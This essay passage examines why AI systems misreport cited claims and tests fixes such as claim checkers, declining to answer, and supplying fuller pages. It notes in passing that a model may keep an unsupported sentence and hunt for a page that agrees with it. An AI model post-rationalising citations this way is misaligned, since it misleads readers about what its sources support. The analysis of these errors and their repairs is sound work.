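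The study by Onweller and colleagues showed that a working link does not necessarily support the claim it is cited for. A model that finds a dead link can also keep its sentence and search for a live page that agrees with it. The new citation would then be post-rationalised, and the sentence would be no more accurate than before.

Checking each claim against its page deals with misreports directly, but the checker makes mistakes too. Rao and colleagues cite a checker called SemanticCite, which classifies support for citations with 84% accuracy. Suppose a report contains 100 claims, 20 of them unsupported, and the checker is right 84% of the time for both kinds:

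unsupported claims flagged: 0.84 × 20 ≈ 17

supported claims flagged: 0.16 × 80 ≈ 13

Deleting every flagged claim would reduce the unsupported share from 20% to about 5%, though it would also remove 13 good claims. This repair would be useful, but it wouldn't show what caused the errors. The 17 unsupported claims it removes could come from outdated memory, a page that a tool cut short, or two figures that the model mixed up, and the checker would flag them all for the same reason.

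Checkers vary in quality. The entailment checkers that Abbas and colleagues tested did little better than guessing on claims that models made from memory. The team compared ten detection methods, and acting on even the best one did not make the citations more accurate about where the claims came from.

### Declining to answer

A chatbot can avoid a misreport by saying it could not verify the answer. Walters and colleagues ended most prompts with a fixed line that offered this option, which may help explain why adding the line made Luna accept fewer false claims.

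The figures from Joren and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much a perfect rule would help if it made a model decline to answer whenever its context lacked the information. The models are obsolete, but the calculation shows how much the benefit depends on the model.

| | Wrong answers the rule would prevent | Wrong answers it would leave | Correct answers it would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
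| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 8 | 12 |

The rule would prevent most of Claude's errors and lose few correct answers. For GPT-4o, it would prevent only half of the errors and remove more correct answers than wrong ones. Those correct answers probably came from memory or a good guess from partial information. The remaining errors are more informative about the cause, because missing text can't explain them.

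### When one repair hides another cause

Giving a model more to read can correct an error that its memory helped cause. Suppose the invented scores for the Alder Museum came from a snippet that mentions £12 once. The full page repeats the new price and dates it, which raises the score for "£12" from 1.8 to 2.6, while the score for the old price, "£8", stays at 2.0. The model now answers correctly. A model with no memory of the old price might have answered correctly from the snippet alone. The error needed both the short snippet and the outdated memory, so correcting it with a longer text doesn't show that the snippet was the only cause.

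More text does not always help. Abbas and colleagues varied the number of retrieved passages from one to ten and found no significant change in how often values came from the model's memory. They added passages rather than replacing snippets with full pages, so a longer extract from one good source might still help.

Testing the repairs separately and together would show the cause more clearly. A tester could ask about the Alder Museum and about a museum that opened after the training cutoff, giving the model either a snippet or the full page, with and without context-aware decoding. If the decoding helps only with the Alder Museum, it probably works by weakening the memory of the old price. If it helps equally with both, it is probably correcting errors in the writing. If it helps with the snippet but not the full page, the longer text has already overcome the model's memory.
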